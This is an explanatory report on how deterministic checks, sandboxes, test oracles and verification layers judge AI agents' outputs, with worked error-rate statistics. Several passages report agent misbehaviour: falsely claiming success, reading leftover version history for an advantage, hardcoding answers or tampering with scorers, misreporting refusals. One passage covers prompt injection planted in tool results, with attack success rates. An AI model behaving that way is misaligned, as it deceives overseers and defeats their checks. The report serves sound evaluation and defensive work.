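# Deterministic Checks and Sandbox Tests for the Outputs of AI Agents

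## What deterministic checks and sandboxes are

A deterministic check is ordinary code that inspects an output and always gives the same result for the same input. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an AI system, or code it has written, can run without access to real systems. Software developers and AI researchers use both to decide whether to accept the work of AI agents, which now return working code and change databases as well as write text. The checks outside the agent that determine whether its work is accepted make up a verification layer.

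### Agents and what they return

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool (a web search, a file editor, a command line), reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. The model itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its context, runs its tool calls and ends the run. The definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) also requires at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. This requirement is meant to address cases where an agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. De Macedo considers telling the model not to do this the weakest kind of control, and ordinary code that compares the claim with the real state of the system a much better one.

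In an older use of the word "harness", an evaluation harness gives an agent a set of tasks and grades the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that such an evaluation of "an agent" grades the model and its agent harness together.

Agents produce statements, code and changes to a system, often all in one run. For example, a coding agent may edit four files, install a package and then describe what it did. A checker can compare a statement with an outside record, such as the paper it cites, and can run the code. To verify a change to a system, it should inspect the system itself. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports in its last message that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

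Any check needs a specification, which states what a correct output must satisfy. The specification for a login page might require the page to reject empty passwords, and a test can submit an empty password to confirm that it does. Agents often run such tests while they work and revise their code until it passes. A held-out test is hidden from the agent while it works, so the result does not influence what the agent writes.

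A request is underspecified when it leaves out or blurs something the agent needs to fulfil it as intended. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of graded tasks) for technical work at the command line. A task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path. A competent agent can fail this task because the request didn't specify the path.

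### Sandboxes

Seeing what a program does requires running it, and a program written by a language model may do damage. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe a sandbox they built at OpenAI to stop such programs from altering the host machine, gaining lasting access to it, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. A software layer imitated the host's resources to keep the programs separate from the host, and firewall rules blocked every network connection that the experiment did not need.

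Isolation also helps measurement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the sandboxes used in agent evaluations as clearly defined worlds, with specific files and tool definitions that make a run reproducible. Data left over from earlier runs can distort the results. Anthropic's engineers saw their model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

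An intact sandbox limits where an agent can act, but the agent can still do harm inside it, for instance by deleting files in its workspace without authorization. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) classifies this as a permission failure and distinguishes it from a sandbox failure, in which a process escapes its technical boundary and approval rules can no longer constrain it.

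### Programs, model judges and human reviewers

When an agent cites a paper, a program can check, without interpreting anything, whether the paper's DOI (digital object identifier, the registered code that leads to a publication) resolves. Checking whether the cited passage supports the agent's claim requires interpreting the text, so a team may use a model judge, a language model that it asks to assess the output. A human reviewer is well suited to decide whether a patch (a set of edits to existing code) is worth merging, because that depends on where the project is going and who will have to maintain the result.

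Anthropic's engineers recommend deterministic checks where possible, model judges where needed, and human graders sparingly. Deterministic checks are fast, cheap and easy to debug, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A model judge can grade free-form answers, but its verdict can change between runs, and someone has to compare its grades with those of experts before relying on them. Expert human graders are slow and expensive.

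A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same output, even when its rule is wrong. Anthropic gives an example of a wrong rule from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The grader expected 96.124991… and rejected "96.12". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less constraining harness, the score rose to 95%.

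A check can also pass work that failed. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited a benchmark in which agents change records in a database and a program compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce. To compute the target, the program resets the database and replays the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, which takes its verdict earlier. Chen's harness, however, scored each episode again after the session had ended, so it read the reference solution's state instead of the agent's. The labels recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions against a clean database.

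Such faults are hard to find because a failed check looks like the agent's mistake. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on coding agents that rebuild defunct software, lists 28 defects in its own verifier. Of these, 24 denied credit for correct work and 2 accepted faulty work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

The "same input" also has to include everything the check reads, such as a clock or a network. A DOI lookup, for example, depends on a registry that may be down. Programmers call a test flaky when it both passes and fails on unchanged code, and something the test reads may well have changed between runs.

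### Accepted, rejected, unresolved

A verification layer accepts an output when the required checks pass, rejects it when a check fails, and leaves it unresolved when the layer lacks the information or authority to decide. Leaving a case unresolved is a form of abstention, which means explicitly declining to answer or approve instead of guessing. Model judges can also abstain, and Anthropic suggests giving them an explicit "Unknown" option.

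Systems with only two verdicts tend to treat "not rejected" as "verified". In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested citation checkers on real and faulty bibliography entries. The simplest one checked only whether an entry's DOI resolves, and it flagged 22% of the faulty entries in the main comparison. A reader who took the absence of a flag as verification would have trusted the other 78%. Some faulty entries carry the real DOI of a different work, which resolves, and many references have no DOI (fewer than half of the valid entries in the benchmark had one).

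How unresolved cases are counted can change a headline figure a good deal. Kim and colleagues also tested their own rule-based checker, which they treat as an upper bound because they developed it alongside the benchmark. It caught 82% of the faulty entries when abstentions counted as approvals, and 99% when the score covered only the 86% of entries that it decided. Chen describes a more cautious convention from an audit by Gao and Zhou, who report the score as a range from $P/N$ to $(P+U)/N$, where $P$ is the number of passes and $U$ the number of unknowns among $N$ records.

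### Counting the errors

Apart from the unresolved cases, a verdict and the truth can combine in four ways. The table shows them with invented numbers for a check on 1,000 outputs, 200 of which are faulty.

| | Output is sound | Output is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepts** | correct acceptance: $a = 760$ | false acceptance: $b = 50$ |
| **Check rejects** | false rejection: $c = 40$ | correct rejection: $d = 150$ |

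A false acceptance is a faulty output that passes the check, and a false rejection is a sound output that the check refuses. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the check rejects:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{d}{b+d} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

The false-acceptance rate is the remainder, $b/(b+d) = 25\%$. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that the check refuses, $c/(a+c) = 40/800 = 5\%$. Someone who has just received a rejection wants a different number, the precision of a rejection, or the share of rejected outputs that really are faulty:

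$$\text{precision of a rejection} = \frac{d}{c+d} = \frac{150}{190} \approx 79\%$$

Precision depends on how common faults are. If $p$ is the share of faulty outputs, $D$ the detection rate and $R$ the false-rejection rate, precision equals $pD / (pD + (1-p)R)$. If the same check is run on 1,000 outputs of which only 20 are faulty, it rejects 15 of the faulty outputs and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so precision drops to 15 in 64, or about 23%. Kim and colleagues find the same effect for citations. If about 2% of references are faulty, which they consider realistic for a conference, the best checkers find one real fault in every six to ten flags, and the most aggressive find fewer than one in 35.

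Sorting outputs into the table's columns requires somebody to know which outputs are sound. For code, this can be the hardest part. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators keep uncertain labels in their records rather than force each patch into one column. They call patches that pass a given set of tests "plausible", which is a weaker claim than "correct".

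### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Many studies report a "false-positive rate", but not always for the same error. In code grading, a positive is usually a pass. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, defines a false positive as buggy code that passes. In citation checking, a positive is a flagged reference, so a false positive in Kim and colleagues' study is a good reference that a checker flagged.

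Work on code uses "false positive" in both senses. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.85%, where the errors are incorrect patches that passed their tests. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports 50%, but there the errors are flags on code that may work, most often raised because the code lacked exception handling. The two rates measure opposite mistakes, so they should not be compared. From here on, this report calls the first kind "false acceptance" and the second "false rejection", terms that Wu and colleagues also use.

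The 1.85% is 4 of the 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix. Its denominator is a group of accepted outputs, whereas a false-acceptance rate is a share of all faulty outputs. In the invented count, 50 of the 810 accepted outputs are faulty, or about 6%, but those same 50 are 25% of all faulty outputs, which is the false-acceptance rate.

### Stated confidence

Some agents state a probability that their output is right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs it rates 80% likely to be right are right. Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank successes above failures, whatever their absolute level. An agent can have one without the other. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out failures.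 If another agent with the same success rate states 95% for every success and 90% for every failure, its discrimination is perfect. Its calibration is poor, however, because every output it rated 90% likely to be right was wrong.

### Where the practice came from

The practice comes from software testing. Long before language models, programmers used test harnesses, which are scripts and stand-in components that run code under controlled conditions. In test-driven development, they turn requirements into tests before they write the program. Researchers at first evaluated model-written code mostly by comparing its text with a reference solution, though a few had begun to run tests instead. In 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, each asking for a short Python function, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They also showed that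 text comparison can mislead, because programs that behaved differently from the reference often overlapped more with its text than programs that did the same job. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole repositories rather than single functions. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and each includes a bug report or feature request that a merged change had already resolved. An evaluator applies the model's patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that existing functions still work. The patch counts as a solution only if all of them pass. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Anthropic reports that models have since passed 80% on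 SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI released in 2024 to remove defective tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, but after a later audit OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

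## What theory says a check can establish

Testing a program means running it on a chosen input and checking whether the result is right. This requires a procedure that can tell right results from wrong ones, which software researchers call a test oracle. The difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications on the subject and related areas. It found that researchers had paid far more attention to generating test inputs than to judging the results, although generated inputs are of little use if nobody knows what the program should return for them.

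Barr and colleagues measure oracles against an imagined ground truth that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They note that an oracle can't, in general, be both.

### Substitutes for a known answer

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can compare the program with a reference implementation, which is a separately written program for the same job. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) did this with 27 student programs for a simple anti-missile system. They ran a million tests with 241 results each, too many to check by hand, so they compared every result with that of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but programs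 that agree may still contain the same fault.

Regression testing uses the old version of a program as the reference. SWE-bench uses regression tests to check whether a patch has broken existing functions, which assumes that the old behaviour was right.

An invariant is a property that every correct result must have. In a sorted list, for example, each element should be at least as large as the one before it. A tool called Daikon proposes invariants by running a program many times and keeping the candidate properties that no run violates. If the program has a bug, Daikon can propose the buggy behavior as an invariant. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

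A metamorphic relation connects the results of several runs of a program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program for the exponential function $e^x$. A tester who doesn't know the value of $e^{0.3}$ can still check whether the program's results for $0.3$ and $-0.3$ multiply to 1, because $e^{0.3} \cdot e^{-0.3} = 1$. If the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. A program that passes may still be wrong, since one that computes $2^x$ by mistake satisfies the same relation.

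Invariants and metamorphic relations are partial oracles, which can reject many wrong programs but let some through. Where no automatic oracle is good enough, the last resort is a person, who may know about expectations that nobody wrote down.

### Why no checker works for every program

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it behaves correctly on every input. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

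No algorithm can always tell whether a program squares its input, because such a checker could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable. Given any program $P$, we can build a new program that first runs $P$ and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when $P$ eventually stops. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether $P$ stops, which no algorithm can do for every $P$.

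Any real checker must therefore sometimes accept a faulty program, reject a sound one or fail to give an answer. Many tools are designed to err by rejecting sound programs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes an analysis of this kind for scripts that an agent may run. It computes a set of effects, such as writing a file or contacting a server, that includes every effect the script can produce and possibly others. If the script's permissions allow everything in the set, the script can't exceed them. Otherwise, the script may still be harmless, because the disallowed effects may be ones it can't produce.

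The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A particular program can still have a proof of correctness, and many do. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that a bounded run can settle, such as whether a program returns 9 for the input 3 within ten seconds.

### What a run of passed tests shows

Testing answers the bounded questions one at a time, and statistics can sometimes extend the answers to inputs that nobody tried. Suppose a program fails on a share $q$ of the inputs it will meet in use. If a tester draws $n$ of those inputs independently and at random, the program passes all of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give it a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

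$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $q \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a program passes all $n$ independent tests, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the same as a 95% probability that this program's failure rate is below the bound.

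Knight and Leveson, for example, admitted a student's program to their experiment only after it had passed 200 random tests, which puts its failure rate below about 1.5%. In the million tests that followed, the worst of the 27 programs failed 9,656 times, or 0.97%.

Lowering the bound to one failure in a million inputs takes three million passes, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Passing eight random tests, roughly the number in a HumanEval problem, would exclude only failure rates above about 31% (using the exact formula, since $3/n$ is less accurate for so few tests). The tests in such small suites are usually not random. A programmer who tries an empty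 list may find a fault that thousands of typical inputs would miss, but the number of passes on hand-picked inputs doesn't give a failure rate.

The derivation also assumes that the program was finished before the tester drew the tests. An agent that can read the tests breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, it writes a table of the $n$ expected answers, which passes every test and fails on everything else. The probability of a clean run is then 1, whatever the failure rate, so a clean run gives no evidence about other inputs.

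Selecting programs by their test results can make a pass misleading even if the agent never reads the tests. Suppose the agent submits 20 programs that each fail on 10% of inputs, and a harness keeps any that pass 30 random tests. Each program has about a 4% chance of passing. If the harness draws new tests for each program, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 58%. For $m$ programs written without feedback from the tests, a safe bound on the failure rate is about $(3 + \ln m)/n$, which is $6/n$ for $m = 20$. There is no such simple correction if the agent reads each failure and revises its code. Held-out tests restore the original assumption as long as their results don't reach the agent, and researchers have measured how far scores on them fall below scores on visible tests. If the agent writes the tests itself, it can also put the same misunderstanding into the code and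 the expected answer.

### Proof relative to a specification

A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, not just those a tester happened to draw. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. In Dafny, a language built for verified programs, the programmer attaches conditions to the code. Dafny's verifier translates these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Relying on Dafny means trusting both the translation and the solver, which are much more software than Lean's kernel.

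It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so an agent may produce it by trial and error. Mathematicians also use such checkers on machine-written proofs. But a verification layer must reject proofs with gaps, because both languages let an author assume a statement without proving it. It must also keep the agent from changing the specification.

A proof establishes that the code meets the specification as written. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the result be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will correctly confirm this. Requiring the result to contain the same elements as the input, each as often as before, excludes the empty list but still permits a program that takes a year to finish. The proof can't reveal that the author forgot to require speed, because the checker compares the code only with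 the written specification. Testing has the same weakness, since every expected answer also comes from somebody's idea of what the program should do.

Metere's proposal shows how narrow a useful specification can be. It concerns "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a server, and the goal is to prove that a session never involves an undeclared capability. Metere leaves the language model unverified, treats it as an adversary that may request anything, and places a deterministic gate between its tool calls and the real system. A separate tool searches short sequences of tool calls for violations. With 10 declared capabilities and sequences of 8 calls, it must cover $11^8$ possibilities, about 214 million.

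Even a complete proof that an agent stays within its declared capabilities would not show that it did its task. An agent with permission to delete files can still delete the wrong ones. Metere also allows a skill to declare more capabilities than it needs, which makes the property easier to prove but less informative. The evidence so far is a worked example and unit tests, in a preprint from the consultancy that publishes the software.

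### How many accepted outputs are right

Most checks are neither sound nor complete, so how much an acceptance is worth also depends on the agent. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's outputs that are right, $t$ the share of right outputs that the check accepts, and $f$ the false-acceptance rate. Of all outputs, $p \cdot t$ are right and accepted, while $(1-p) \cdot f$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

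$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

If a check accepts every right output ($t = 1$) and 10% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.1$), the share of accepted outputs that are right depends on how often the agent succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, that share is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.07)$, or 81%. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, it is $0.05/(0.05 + 0.095)$, or 34%. To raise the weaker agent's share to 99%, the check could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong outputs.

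A check's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, depends on the agent, because different agents make different mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) graded programs from 17 models with HumanEval's original tests and took a much larger test suite as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reported that weaker models produce more false positives, but it measured a different rate, the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

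Both results can hold at once. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and the tests accept every right program. With Iyengar's two rates, about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, against 88% of the weak model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more likely to be right. Someone who changes the model therefore needs to measure $f$ again.

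### Why more attempts do not raise the share

Having an agent retry until an output passes a check raises the chance of getting an accepted output. If the attempts are independent and their success rate stays the same, an accepted output is no more likely to be correct than it would be without retries.

To see this, write $a = p\,t$ for the probability that one attempt is right and accepted, and $s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$ for the probability that it is accepted at all. The first accepted output is right with probability

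$$a + (1-s)\,a + (1-s)^2 a + \dots = \frac{a}{s},$$

because every rejection leads back to the same situation. This is the accepted share again. With a limit of $N$ attempts, the probability of ending with a right output is $\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$, a formula that Iyengar derives for a random choice among the accepted outputs. For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, with the same check as before, the numbers are:

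| Attempts allowed | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| no limit | 34% | 66% | 0% |

Ten attempts greatly increase the number of right outputs, but they also increase the number of wrong outputs that pass the check by the same factor. Someone who counts only the right outputs will miss the second increase.

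When tasks vary in difficulty, the share of accepted outputs that are right can fall as the agent makes more attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% on the other half. After one attempt per task, 68% of the accepted outputs are right. With no limit on attempts, every task eventually yields an accepted output, and the share drops to 58% because the hard tasks then contribute as many accepted outputs as the easy ones. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern on HumanEval. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong.

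They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A right program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost a set number of points, and a task without an accepted program scored 0. With a loss of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with computing treated as free. In some settings with a high loss, the best number was zero. This follows from the formula, since at a loss of 4 points, accepting an output raises the expected score only if more than 80% of accepted outputs are right. The agent in the earlier example, with 81% of its accepted outputs right, is barely above that threshold. But the best number of attempts varied a lot between models at lower losses, and nobody knows the true ratio of harm to benefit for most real uses.

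The limit disappears if the check never accepts a wrong output. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the example. A false rejection then only means another attempt, so a weak agent with enough attempts can do well. A false rejection does more harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes software issues, with a model judge that could veto its patches. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of issues without the judge and 25.1% with it, because the judge rejected correct patches.

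A second way around this limit is to rank the accepted outputs and choose the top scorer. This can help if the highest-scoring outputs are right more often than the average accepted one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Iyengar found that choosing by a combined score gave a right answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same score gave a right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

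### When several checks help

Requiring an output to pass several checks also raises the accepted share, because it reduces $f$. If two checks each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong outputs pass both. For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the accepted share rises from 34% to 84%. However, additional checks can also reject more right outputs. If three independent checks each accept 95% of right outputs, only 86% of right outputs pass all three.

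Independence is a strong assumption. The probability that a wrong output passes both checks is

$$f_1 \times P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{output is wrong and the first accepted it}).$$

The second factor equals $f_2$ only if wrong outputs that pass the first check are no more likely than other wrong outputs to pass the second. If 8% of wrong outputs pass both checks instead of 1%, the accepted share in the example is 40%, hardly better than with one check.

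Knight and Leveson's experiment tested a similar assumption about programs. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority result, believing that the versions would rarely fail on the same input. In the experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs, each working alone from the same carefully revised specification. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times. With independent failures, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

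Some of the shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails with limited numerical precision. Others had to check whether three points lie on a line, which is true if they form an angle of zero or 180 degrees, and forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working independently make mistakes in the same place.

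The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated, though by less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students and finds that groups of versions are more reliable on average than single programs.

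Model judges share errors too. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A single judge chosen at random accepted about half of them. Six or more judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, compared with about 15% if each had erred independently at that rate. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one therefore raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of right answers rose proportionally less, from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA the extra calls helped, because the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. In general, a majority vote raises the share of accepted answers that are right only if it multiplies the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones.

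Checks that use different evidence, such as a test that runs the code and a query that reads the database, should be less likely to miss the same faults than two judges reading the same text. Their separate error rates don't show how often both miss a fault, so a tester has to run both on the same known-faulty outputs and count those that pass both. If none of 300 randomly chosen faulty outputs passes both, the rule of three puts the joint rate below about 1%. Butler and Finelli argue that, for the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software demands, no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

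## How test environments for agents are built

To estimate how often an agent succeeds, or how often a check errs, a tester needs many runs that start under the same conditions. An agent edits files, sends messages and overwrites records as it works, so the tester needs an environment that a program can rebuild for every run.

Published test environments differ in what they contain. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline in which agents serve customers. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents working email, payment and code-hosting services to test how easily an attacker can get them to do harm. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how much electricity agents use when their models run at different numerical precisions.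 It measures energy per completed task, so it needed a reliable automatic test of completion.

### From machine image to reset

A machine image is a stored copy of an operating system and its installed programs. If every run starts from the same unchanged image, a software update can't change the results halfway through a study. A container is an isolated environment launched from such an image. Feng and colleagues start 12 containers for each run, one for the agent and others for the services it uses. Abkin and colleagues identify each model file by its hash, a short code that changes whenever the file changes.

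Yao and colleagues designed their databases by hand, kept them as simple as they could, and had GPT-4 write code to generate the entries. Their shop database has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Feng and colleagues have a language model prepare a separate situation for each test, such as a mailbox containing an email with a password. Their software records the model's setup steps and replays them exactly on later runs, so the starting data stay the same. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which presents a benchmark in the style of τ-bench, draws its ten databases from public data instead.

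The environment's clock also needs a fixed date. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, and a test requires the agent to accept a return on 10 March for an order delivered on 1 March. If the environment used the real date, the test would start to fail agents that correctly refuse the return in April.

Random choices are harder to handle, because a tester wants some of them to vary. Programs generate pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Abkin and colleagues use seed 1 for the first repetition of every task, seed 2 for the second, and so on, at each precision they compare. In the first repetition, the model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of one), which makes the attempt repeatable. They base their statistics on the later repetitions, where the model samples its tokens, because a repeatable attempt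 shows only one path the agent might take. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) turned off sampling in the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench, but still averaged five runs to allow for variation in the simulated customer.

The tester must then decide what the agent can reach. Abkin and colleagues give the agent one tool per family of tasks instead of a general command line. In the database tasks, the agent can use this tool to inspect the tables, run a read-only query or submit an answer. A Linux feature restricts which files and network connections a process can use.

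An environment also limits time, model responses and text length, and these limits can decide the result. In their main experiment, Abkin and colleagues gave the agent 24 responses per attempt and a context of 16,384 tokens. About two thirds of its attempts to repair a software library ended at one of these limits, while in the other task families 389 of 399 attempts ended with a submission. They repeated the repair tasks with up to 250 responses and four times the context. Running out of responses and submitting a wrong answer both count as failures, so their harness records the cause of each failure.

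Each run gets a fresh copy of the environment. Feng and colleagues also give parallel runs separate networks and service data, so one agent's emails can't end up in another's mailbox. The scorer has to read a run's copy before a reset destroys it, which the harness in Chen's audit failed to do.

Sometimes the test environment breaks. Abkin and colleagues exclude an attempt if its energy record is incomplete or if a process it started is still running at the end. They don't replace excluded attempts, because doing so could let the outcome influence which attempts count. They excluded only 2 of the 638 attempts in the main experiment. Feng and colleagues count a run as successful only if it ends without an infrastructure failure, so a crashed service lowers their success rate just as a failed attack does.

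### Three records of a run

Feng and colleagues keep three records of each run. The conversation log contains the user's messages and the agent's replies. The tool log lists every tool call with its arguments and result. The final state consists of the files, emails, payments and other records in the environment when the run ends.

A gateway between the agent and the services writes the tool log. It can also alter a result on the way back to the agent, which lets testers imitate an attacker who has planted instructions in an email or a web page. The log keeps both the original and altered results so that testers can tell whether an agent misread correct data or received false data.

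Each test case specifies a harm to look for $g$, a starting state $s_0$ and a verifier $V_g$. The verifier is a short Python program that receives the two logs, written together as $\tau$, and the final state $s_T$, and returns

$$y = V_g(\tau, s_T) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where 1 means that the harm occurred. Suppose the harm is a payment to an attacker's account. The verifier can ask the payment service whether such a transfer exists, since it runs while the sandbox is still active.

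The verifier checks the final state wherever that is enough to decide the result. Otherwise it uses the tool log, which shows what the agent tried to do, though a call may have had no effect. It uses the agent's reply only when the text itself is the harm, for example when it contains a password, because an agent may say it refused a request that it carried out, or say it complied when it changed nothing.

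A language model writes each verifier once, and the same program then judges every run of that case. If the verifier crashes or doesn't match the format of the tool calls, the system generates a new one. The system would not replace a verifier that runs smoothly but tests the wrong condition. A second agent plays the attacker and reports whether it succeeded, and the verifier runs only after a reported success. This keeps false claims of harm out of the results, but it also leaves out any harm the attacker failed to notice.

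Across four agent frameworks, attacks through the user's messages succeeded in 90.6% of runs, and attacks that could also alter tool results succeeded in 93.9%. Without an attack, the agents completed 70.5% of their legitimate tasks. Feng and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap between 70.5% and 90.6% to the fact that attackers can adapt their messages. But completing a legitimate task and causing a specified harm are different outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

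### Hiding the answers and testing the scorer

An agent that can read the answers or edit the scoring program can pass without doing the task, so Abkin and colleagues keep expected answers, reference queries and private random seeds outside the agent's workspace. Their verifier runs once, after the agent submits its result, and ignores anything the submitted code reports about its own success.

Even when the answers are hidden, an agent may be able to work out one result and write it into the program as a constant. Where this is possible, the verifier generates new inputs from the private seeds and runs the submission on them. To check repairs to a library of graph algorithms, it compares the library's results with those of independent implementations on 32 random graphs.

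Before each experiment, Abkin and colleagues tested the scorer and the sandbox with deliberately wrong submissions and forbidden actions. Their tests fall into six categories:

- attempts to read hidden material
- attempts to escape the sandbox
- false claims of success
- answers that don't solve the task
- checks that the repository verifier can tell a sound library from a defective one
- checks that the reference answers can separate right solutions from wrong ones

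The sandbox had to deny the forbidden actions. The verifier had to reject the wrong submissions and accept correct ones, because otherwise a verifier that rejected everything would pass. Such tests can rule out only the faults that someone thought to test for.

Yao and colleagues looked for faults by running each shop task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and examining every task with a low or zero success rate. This is a good way to find ambiguous instructions and correct runs that the scorer rejects. It is less likely to find a scorer that is too lenient, because leniency raises a task's success rate and makes the task less likely to be examined. *When Interfaces Speak* describes another filter, which keeps a task only if its reference action produces exactly the target database. This confirms that the task has a solution, but wrong runs might still pass.

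### A refund from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an agent to refund order 1002, a camera that cost 640 dollars. Shop policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 dollars. The agent has tools to look up and cancel orders, request approval and issue refunds. A simulated manager approves any reasonable request.

The environment starts with three orders. The table shows them before the run, as they should be afterwards, and as they are after one faulty run.

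| Order | Paid | Before | Expected after | After the faulty run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 80 dollars | delivered, 0 refunded | delivered, 0 refunded | delivered, 0 refunded |
| 1002 | 640 dollars | delivered, 0 refunded | delivered, 640 refunded | delivered, 640 refunded |
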